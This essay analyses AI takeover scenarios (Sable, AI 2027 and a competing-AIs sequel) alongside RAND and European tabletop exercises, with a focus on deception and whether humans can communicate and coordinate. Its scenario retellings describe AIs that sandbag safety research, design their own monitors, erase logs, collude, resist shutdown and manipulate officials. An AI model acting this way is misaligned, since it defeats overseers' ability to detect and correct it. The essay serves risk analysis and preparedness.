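The Sable scenario is rather slow for a fast takeover. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, explains that the authors deliberately made it especially slow and comprehensible. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, and then skipped to the ending.

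### Whom Sable deceives

Sable deceives almost everyone. Galvanic's engineers don't know what it can do or that it has left, and its employers think they have hired a person. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that when intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. During the plague, nobody suspects an AI. Police arrest a researcher who says his AI suggested the virus as a cure for several diseases, but the logs show his model repeatedly warning him against the plan.

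In SuperSummary's account, Sable never cuts off or forges messages between people who are trying to stop it. It comes closest when it creates divisions between rival companies and their researchers. This resembles Clippy's attack on the security researchers, but its purpose is to slow down competing AIs. By the removal test, interference with communications is absent, because if every message in the story came from its named sender, Sable would lose its freelance income but could replace it by stealing cryptocurrency.

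Deception, however, is necessary. If Galvanic's engineers had understood the overnight run, they would probably not have released Sable the same week. People communicate very well during the plague, and isolating them would have harmed Sable's plan. Governments, laboratories and factories organise an enormous joint effort within months, but against the wrong threat, and they give Sable the world's computing power as part of it.

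Hiding is also risky, because the chance of being discovered grows with time. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that somebody finds convincing evidence of an escaped AI. An AI that needs a week would have a 93% chance of staying hidden. Sable hides for at least about 150 days before the plague, which would lower its chance to 22%. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, Sable would have to keep the daily risk below about one in 1,400. The days aren't really independent, since an AI that hides well one month will probably hide well the next. People may also find the evidence and misread it, as the intelligence agencies do. Still, a plan like Sable's gives defenders many more chances to discover the AI than a plan like Clippy's.

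The careers charity 80,000 Hours retold the story in a 2026 video. *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) describes the video as the charity's own spin on the scenario. The video team listed its changes in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the retelling. The video's Sable is more like today's language models. It reasons in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one mind, and retrains itself instead of steering Galvanic's training. The team also simplified the plague, which comes in several waves in the book. None of the listed changes concerns how people communicate, but reasoning in words might make it harder for Sable to hide, because Galvanic's staff could in principle read its thoughts.

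### Whether an illustrative story can count as evidence

Kraus objects that Sable gets past one obstacle after another with little resistance. In the story, Galvanic does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt the model uncritically, and there are no meaningful regulations. Kraus finds this unrealistic today and much less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable. A sympathetic review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, makes a similar complaint about the whole book. It argues that researchers will probably have lived with powerful and sometimes badly behaved AIs for a while before anyone builds a superintelligence, and that the book barely discusses whether this would help.

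Long stories are also unlikely because every step has to work. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Resources for Part II*, where they write that each choice in a scenario may seem plausible alone, but that a path soon becomes very unlikely as the choices add up.

They reply that many paths lead to the same outcome. According to *Why did you pick this setup?*, Sable had many options, and the story follows one chosen arbitrarily. They compare this with playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, people can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. The same arithmetic can support their argument. If an AI has twenty independent routes to victory, each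 with an 11% chance of working, at least one of them works about 90% of the time.

But the routes are unlikely to be independent. If all twenty require the AI to escape without anyone identifying it, and it has a 30% chance of doing that, its overall chance can't exceed 30%. Clippy and Sable share that step. In both stories an overnight run goes wrong without anyone noticing, and nobody connects the first thefts and break-ins with an AI. The chess comparison also assumes much of what the two sides dispute. People are sure that Stockfish will win because they have watched it win, in a game whose rules give both players equal pieces. As Kraus puts it, intelligence is not the same as power, and humans would have nearly everything at the start of a conflict with Sable.

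Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack the theory behind Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable story. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the argument. They complain that the theory predicts what superintelligent AIs will do but makes no testable predictions about the AIs that come first. When today's AIs are friendly, the theory's defenders can say the AIs are only acting. Barnett et al. reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might also be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

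The Sable scenario is especially hard to test because it predicts that people will see nothing unusual until it is too late, so the absence of visible signs is hardly any evidence either way. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a hidden AI like Sable is at large, and thinks such an AI would leave no visible trace 95% of the time. If they look and find nothing, their estimate should fall only to about 9.5%.

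Commenters under the essay replied that some arguments about AI have to be logical and not empirical, because the worst behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but a story still isn't evidence for it. The theory also has more implications for weaker AIs than either side suggests. If training tends to produce AIs that deceive their overseers, some should try it before they are skilled enough to avoid being caught, and researchers can look for such attempts now.

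Yudkowsky and Soares write that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the story, and they invite sceptics to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. They say they chose the setting because it was plausible and easy to write, and they note that the danger feels more real to some people once they can picture it. That is a reason to be careful with such stories, since each added detail makes the picture more vivid but the exact events less likely. If each step in a story is possible, the story can show that a takeover could happen that way. The Clippy and Sable stories show that an AI could win without first cutting people off from one another, but not how likely that is.

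Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) argues that the details of takeover stories matter because slightly different stories lead to very different policies. Collier also complains that Sable's story depends on AI becoming superhuman very suddenly, an assumption the book barely defends. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments don't need it. Plans for emergency communication also depend on the story. Someone who fears Clippy should set up a way to reach network operators without the internet and decide in advance who may order a shutdown. Those preparations wouldn't help against Sable, because nobody would know there was anything to report. Money would be better spent on checking what AI systems do overnight and tracing who is really renting the chips.

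## AI 2027: leaders who hear the warnings and trust the AI

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), researchers catch the misaligned AI almost three years before it kills anyone, whereas nobody suspects Sable until it is too late. The researchers warn their employer, and the warning later reaches the public, Congress and the committee that could switch the AI off, but the committee votes to keep it running.

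Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027 in April 2025 with four co-authors. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they call the scenario their best guess, not a recommendation. The story splits at the committee's vote into a "slowdown" ending, in which humans keep control, and a "race" ending, in which they die.

### A memo that reaches everyone

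OpenBrain, a fictional company, leads the American AI industry, and its Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. OpenBrain is about to let it design its successor, Agent-5, so instead of trying to escape, it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

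An older and weaker model, Agent-3, tests Agent-4 and finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been using part of their intelligence to spoil the work. Tools that look for telltale patterns inside the network also show copies thinking about deception and takeover during tasks that give them no reason to. The safety researchers write a memo and ask the company to freeze Agent-4. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could give China the lead.

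In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas to executives, officials and members of the safety team. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives to manage OpenBrain jointly. The worried researchers present their case to the committee, and less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is close behind. The chief executive proposes a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

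The humans have solved the two generals' problem by this point. A senator who reads a story on the front page of a national newspaper can be nearly sure that the president has read it too. The committee members have the same information and can act on it together. They fail because six of them judge the evidence too weak to justify what they would lose by stopping Agent-4. One changed vote would have produced a tie, and two would have stopped Agent-4.

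Humans had already caused some of the isolation before the leak. OpenBrain and the government limited knowledge of the strongest models to a small group. New security clearance requirements forced out employees who sympathised with AI safety, partly because they might talk to outsiders, and the government wiretapped the rest to catch spies. OpenBrain had agreed to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before release, but it applied the agreement only to public releases, so the British government knew nothing about the models OpenBrain kept internal. Because of this secrecy, few outsiders could judge the memo when it appeared, and outsiders depended on OpenBrain for nearly everything else they knew about Agent-4.

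### Advice instead of interception

After the vote, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Weaker models still flag some of Agent-4's lies. When staff ask about them, Agent-4 pretends that its research is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. The safety team writes more memos, which are delivered but added to a large pile of other urgent memos.

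In November, Agent-4 finishes Agent-5, which can read OpenBrain's email and internal chat. Agent-5 uses this access to study office politics, though it could also delete or rewrite messages as ELOPe does. It works out what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop and makes sure none appears, while supplying plenty of evidence that makes the committee trust it more. Because Agent-5 has designed much of the system that monitors it, an honest engineer can mistakenly tell the committee, in a signed and unaltered report, that Agent-5 is behaving well.

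By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most of them do so for hours a day. It soon knows nearly everything important that happens in the government, and it passes on useful political gossip, such as what a certain senator might want in return for support. AI 2027 doesn't say that this gossip is false, and the plot doesn't need it to be. But Agent-5 could easily make it up, since an official who relies on Agent-5 to learn what the senator wants may not call her to check.

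In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike, and it promises weapons that can resist them. China's AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. The generals on both sides dislike giving machines more control over weapons, but they speed up the handover. The two countries' AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans.

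An out-of-band check would be difficult here because the obvious people to ask are the enemy's generals, who would deny the claim whether or not it was true. Spies might have caught the lie early on. But once both countries start building, the spies see real factories and missiles, and the claim has become true. The buildup also gives the AIs a robot industry, which produces a million robots a month by the end of the year.

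### Why Agent-5 doesn't stage a coup

According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup in December 2027, but this would be risky because humans could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. It therefore works through the existing political system and mostly obeys the rules. It might blackmail a stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught.

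In August, officials and OpenBrain agreed to have an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anyone detects something suspicious. At the end of 2027 they have working telephones, a way to switch off the machines and a written warning about the AI, but nobody orders a shutdown. Cutting off their communications at this stage would probably hurt Agent-5. The committee let Agent-5's predecessor run because the evidence against it was ambiguous, and an attack on the government's telephones would be much less ambiguous.

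Kokotajlo and his co-authors think December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could plausibly keep control. Over the next two years, the AIs gain enough robots and weapons to overpower everyone, and most people know this but see no sign of treachery. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal under which a single new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

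*AI 2027* is only partly a fast takeover. The AIs go from superhuman programming to superintelligence in about nine months, from March to December 2027, and then take another two and a half years to kill off humanity. This pace suits an AI that relies on trust, because every quiet month makes Agent-5 and its successor look safer. An attacker who blocks telephone calls, by contrast, has to hope that people take a long time to notice. People who predicted disaster appear to have been wrong and become the butt of jokes. Agent-5's critics mostly lose their reputations this way, whereas Clippy has to ruin the reputations of its critics itself.

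By the removal test, interference with communications is absent, because no AI in the story needs to stop or alter a message between humans. Deception is necessary, because two of the six would very probably have changed their votes if the committee had known in October what Agent-4 wanted. Handing the world to a hostile AI would not have served their aim of beating China.

The takeover may not require superhuman persuasion. "AI 2027" deliberately avoids claiming that an AI could talk anyone into anything. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already want to believe the AI is safe. This is convincing for November 2027, when the committee has already decided to go ahead. It is less convincing for 2028, when generals give up control of weapons, because a lobbyist of ordinary talent would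 probably find that hard to arrange in both countries at once.

### How well AI persuades in experiments

AI can already change people's minds better than most human experts, at least in a short written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

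| Human persuaders | How many | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They picked the topics, were given paid preparation time, and could win up to £1,000. Many of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them, which reduced the AI's lead by about a third. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

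The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Asking a persuasive AI for short answers might therefore help protect an official from it.

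Results like these could matter on a committee that splits 6–4. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the human groups. Suppose six of the ten members wanted to stop Agent-4, and it needed to convert two of them. If it had a 48% chance with each, independently, and nobody switched the other way, it would succeed about 87% of the time. With the human groups' conversion rates, it would succeed between 44% and 66% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because committee members hear opposing arguments and have far more at stake than online volunteers.

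The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. Fading matters little for a vote on the same afternoon. It would be a bigger obstacle to a takeover that needs officials' trust for more than two years, but those officials speak to Agent-5 every day, which could renew the effect.

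Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

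This is good evidence against one version of the story, in which Agent-5 slips small biases into its answers and officials gradually adopt opinions they used to reject. However, the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and few people chat with an assistant about economic policy every day. Officials in *AI 2027* would raise AI policy constantly. Most of them also start out on Agent-5's side, so it only needs to keep them there. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, but an official starts one himself if he asks Agent-5 whether he should trust it.

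An adviser can also change what people do without changing what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) ran an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their household budget. The AI generally told them to spend less. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but they understood inflation no better and were about as uncertain as before. Similarly, a general who still distrusts Agent-5 might sign an order it drafted because he has no better idea what to do about China.

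Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion works outside experiments, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder than the experiments suggest. He distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Agent-5 does both. It argues well, and it controls the test results that its listeners would use to check its arguments. None of the experiments gave an AI that kind of control.

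### Officials with defensive AI of their own

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the scenario's timetable for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though cancer has been cured by 2029 in the scenario.

He proposes countering a very persuasive AI by giving each person their own AI, which runs on their device and acts in their interest. The persuasive AI would then face a human helped by a slightly weaker AI. An early example he mentions is a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for false rumours and dangerous links. He would also like people to get their information from a wider range of sources, so that no single AI can control all of it.

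Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would be very hard. But he thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and certain company employees had them, and in his experience many such people already consult several AIs. This approach suits *AI 2027*, in which ten people cast the decisive vote.

Buterin makes similar arguments about the final attack. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined reduction of about 18-fold. He argues that an AI already in a powerful position would be strongly deterred if its attack were very likely to fail at least in part. But he adds that people must want to build these defences, and they may not if the AI they trust tells them there is no need.

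Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, when he shared the essay on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that in the race ending, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Some academics or small companies might learn to do it in 2028, but this would be too late, and Agent-5 might sabotage them. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added in the same discussion that the defensive tools would come from AIs, and that the best AIs are all on the same side. If a tool threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or make a bad one.

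Demski also doubts that having more companies would help, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. A single flaw could then affect every adviser an official consults. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a shared flaw in training has made every AI disloyal, and that each is otherwise disloyal with probability 20%. An official with one adviser has a 52% chance of relying on a disloyal AI. With three advisers, the chance that all of them are disloyal is still about 40%. If each adviser independently had a 52% chance of being disloyal, it would be 14%.

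Tom Davidson, another commenter, was more hopeful, because an AI that avoids inventing useful defences might give itself away. He suggested that OpenBrain could ask both the AI and human experts for the 50 most promising ideas, and treat any excellent idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo answered that outside experts could easily list ten governance reforms that OpenAI isn't carrying out, but few people would take this as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden replied that strong enough pressure from the government and the public would change OpenAI's behaviour, and that OpenBrain's staff have at least that much leverage over their AI. Kokotajlo granted that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted Agent-5, but he had imagined that only a few junior employees would.

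The replies are strong if every leading AI is disloyal and they cooperate with each other. But *AI 2027* partly supports Buterin. Agent-3 is weaker than Agent-4 and not fully honest, yet it finds evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. A defensive AI may not need to be superintelligent, or even perfectly loyal, to notice that something is wrong. The committee hears Agent-3's evidence and votes to continue anyway, so a better detector would help only if its evidence were much harder to dismiss.

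Later corrections seem to work when people hear them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI substantially raised or lowered their belief, depending on its instructions, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants it misled came away trusting AI more than those it told the truth. Correcting them afterwards reversed the effect. This supports getting a second opinion, but someone has to provide an honest one, and a person who has just come to trust the first AI more may see no reason to ask.

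### A scenario with competing AIs

In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the lead and at least one had an AI that was on humanity's side. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores almost exactly this situation, with two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind OpenBrain. It also assumes that Agent-4 resists being shut down, that the US government is somewhat more competent, and that making an AI loyal is slightly easier.

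The same memo now leads to a shutdown. A few months earlier, a NeuroMorph model removed a safety check from a hospital's medication system and four patients died, so the public and the government are more willing to act. When the memo reaches the *New York Times*, the president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it makes Elara-3 look suspicious too.

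Human scientists find the results ambiguous because the two witnesses accuse each other and the scientists cannot check either account. Someone who receives contradictory messages over two channels has the same problem of not knowing which to believe. But the scientists also have the earlier evidence from OpenBrain, and they conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. On that basis, the president orders OpenBrain to turn Agent-4 off.

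By then Chinese hackers have stolen another copy of Agent-4, which handled much of OpenBrain's security and let them take it. Agent-4 has also allied itself with DeepCent's model. When Chinese researchers ask DeepCent's model about the American test results, it encourages them to think the United States rejected Agent-4 for refusing to serve American power. Agent-4 then publishes itself across the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries under its own name. It tells them the same story and offers its help, while tens of thousands of disguised online accounts spread the message. More than a dozen governments begin to use Agent-4, including those of Russia, India and Brazil.

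These governments can still talk to one another. The US government warns the others about Agent-4, offers them computing power and invites them to inspect its data centres. They discuss the offer and turn it down because they already suspect American motives. Misinforming works here through disagreement, since each government relies on a different AI to judge whether the others are telling the truth. A video call between two presidents would confirm who was speaking but would not show which of their AI advisers was honest.

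Agent-4 and the Chinese AI estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that chance depends on setting humans against each other. In December, an Iranian drone swarm attacks an Elaris data centre. On Elara-3's advice, the United States retaliates but doesn't escalate. The two hostile AIs then contact Elara-3 directly and propose a public treaty to limit AI development and a secret agreement to divide space beyond Earth. They would get three-quarters, and Elara-3 would get the rest on behalf of the United States and its allies.

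Kokotajlo commented that all this seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. He also conceded that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The new scenario's main author is more hopeful than his colleagues about making AI loyal, and the humans' partial success depends on Elara-3 being honest.

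Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House. The other two AIs tell their governments about the treaty but not the secret agreement, so China's leaders don't learn that their own AI has bargained away their future. Washington could easily tell them, but it has little reason to, because the agreement leaves the United States in charge of the Earth. Elara-3 later helps to overthrow the Chinese government.

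## RAND's exercises: officials respond to a rogue AI attack

Kokotajlo and his co-authors decide how every official in their scenario behaves. RAND instead presented a similar crisis to a mix of officials and analysts and recorded what they wanted to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise named Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in the spring of 2025. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 runs across nine crisis scenarios in the larger series, and says they are meant for preparedness rather than prediction.

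### Two turns, a week apart

Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

The first turn begins after an attack on software-controlled machines, including driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. The agents haven't communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

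Fifty people took part, in four groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth group, which had no analysts, while the third group had one official and nine junior analysts among its 12 members. Because the groups differed so much, a view that all four shared is a better guide to how a real government might react than a view from only one.

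### Three suspects and three incompatible responses

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
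| Rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop the AI from spreading | Essential partner |

A government can't easily rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation against an AI. People in every group wanted the United States to get faster at tracing attacks that involve AI.

Uncertainty about the attacker could stall a response even if every message got through, officials were honest with each other, and they all agreed on the odds. If the right response does a certain amount of good and a wrong one does one and a half times as much harm, officials should act on a suspicion only if they are more than 60% sure of it. If they put the chance that China is responsible at 40%, a rogue AI at 35% and terrorists at 25%, waiting looks better than any of the three responses.

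But waiting does harm too, and Clippy needed only about a week to win. If a week's delay does half as much harm as the right response would do good, the threshold falls from 60% to 40%. The same officials would then be close to acting against China, despite a 60% chance that it wasn't responsible. The players' comments suggest this danger is real. In all four runs, they worried about further attacks and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. In a conflict with China, they would also lose the partner they thought they needed against an AI.

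The agents in the exercise don't identify themselves, but they don't lie about the attack either. A more deceptive AI could plant evidence. Suppose officials begin by thinking China and an AI are equally likely to be responsible, and then find code that looks like the work of a known Chinese hacking group. If they expect to find such code 80% of the time when China is responsible and 10% of the time when an AI is, they should become 89% sure that it was China. But if an AI would plant such code 80% of the time, they should still think the two are equally likely. Officials who underestimate how often an AI would do this would be too confident that China was responsible.

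The players' most useful answer was to look for measures that make sense whoever is responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Officials could start on these before they were even 60% sure who was responsible. The measures would be most valuable in the first days, since isolating a few data centres does little against agents that have already spread worldwide.

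Even a correct finding that an AI was responsible would not establish whether the attack was deliberate or an accident, which the players also wanted to know. Gruetzemacher reserves escalating measures for an AI that resists, and recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents. He also argues that a response should still work when detection and verification work badly, which is hard to achieve if the choice of response depends on their results.

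### What the players asked for

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. They would also have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because a compromised machine might not respond to a shutdown command sent through its software.

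Participants wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States hadn't done the thinking needed to write one. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care. In the second turn, every group looked for ways to attack the AI, from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Those weapons could easily destroy the responders' own telephones and radios too, so people would be cutting themselves off, as they do in the Clippy story.

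All four groups recommended responses that would need large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. But only one group pointed out that an AI like this would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and that responders would need a separate, trusted way to communicate. The other three groups may have agreed but not mentioned it because they had only two hours. Or they may have overlooked the problem, which is easy to do in a meeting where everyone can hear each other.

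Every group also wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would know how to use it. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Asking civilians to destroy machines is riskier if the AI can forge government announcements, because it could direct people to the wrong ones.

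### What the exercise didn't test

By the removal test, Robot Insurgency contains no interference with communications. The players talk as one group, and an expert gives them true briefings and answers their questions. Even so, by the second turn many of them think an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents have spread so far. RAND's designers chose how far the agents spread, so the exercise is evidence about how people would react to such an AI, not about whether an AI could spread that far.

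The exercise also ends when the players recommend a course of action to the president, so nobody has to ring a power company, persuade a factory owner to stop production or get a call through to Beijing. An AI would probably struggle to stop a dozen officials in Washington from meeting, because they can travel to the same building. It would have many more chances to interfere when they tried to carry out their decision.

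RAND may repeat the scenario with players who can trace the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure, either of which would make the players' job easier. Smith and colleagues don't mention plans for runs with cut communication lines or forged briefings, which would make the job harder.

An exercise simulating a loss of communications might put the players in separate rooms and disconnect the one acting as defence secretary halfway through. The others would have to decide whether to wait, send someone to find her or go ahead without her. Other people could play network operators and foreign governments, and the players' decisions would count only once these people received and believed them. Researchers could then measure how much time the players lose and whether a rule agreed beforehand, such as shutting down by default after an hour of silence, reduces the delay.

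Forged briefings would mislead the players but leave them free to talk. Half of them might receive a forged intelligence report that blames China, while the other half receive the genuine report, which blames nobody. Players who compared notes would notice the conflict within minutes and have to work out which report was real. If everyone received the same forgery, comparing notes wouldn't help, and somebody would have to contact the agency that had supposedly written it. Officials can also receive a false briefing that nobody forged, as American commanders did in 1979 with a mistaken missile warning.

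Some runs would need to include only true briefings, because players who expect forgeries may reject genuine warnings. A group that catches every forgery but ignores half of the true reports hasn't clearly done better than a trusting one. Four runs would also be too few, because if groups missed a forged briefing 30% of the time, there would still be about a 24% chance of seeing no misses. With twelve runs, that chance would fall to about 1%.

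### Governments that depend on the developer

In table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, officials knew which AI was involved but had trouble finding out what it could do. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on them in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

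In their crisis, criminals rather than a rogue AI carry out large-scale cyberattacks, using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government has publicly backed and funded. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards becomes available for anyone to download, so the government can no longer solve the problem by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

The officials had no reliable way to test FlowGPT and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. The developer had an obvious reason to play down the danger. The government did too, because acting against FlowGPT would mean admitting its own failure and damaging a company it had funded. American officials might be in a similar position. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up.

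A rogue AI could exploit this dependence by misleading the developer's staff, as Agent-5 does at OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. The staff would then pass its account on to every minister in good faith, so the AI would not need to tamper with their messages.

The European officials wanted independent technical experts, and saw public funding and government contracts as ways to get more information from developers. Somani and colleagues suggest mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers seem especially useful because they can reach a minister without going through the company's management. But they may share their employer's false beliefs if they have seen only the same dashboards as management.

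### When an incident becomes an emergency

In the European sessions, officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. A year earlier, Somani and colleagues had found that such thresholds were missing. They recommend that developers write clear procedures for escalating a warning and practise them regularly.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) offers one possible set of thresholds. It lists seven warning signs, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and proposes a scale from 0 to 5.

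| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same warning sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more warning signs in one case, evidence of deliberate concealment, and measurable harm |
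| 5 | Controls have fundamentally failed, corrections don't work and there is large-scale harm |

An agreed scale could shorten the argument over whether there is an emergency, provided officials decide beforehand what they must do at each level. They would need to act by level 4, because few ways to contain the AI remain at level 5. The scale would have helped RAND's American players less in their first turn, because they couldn't have counted the deaths in Los Angeles as an AI incident until they knew an AI had caused them. An AI that hides its work well can also keep its level on the scale low.

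### Plans for communicating over compromised systems

It is unclear whether any government or AI company has published a plan for communicating during an AI emergency when its normal systems are compromised. AI companies do expect an emergency like this. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe, which they thought would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed holding preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. But the planning Curi describes mainly aims to educate members of Congress before they write new laws.

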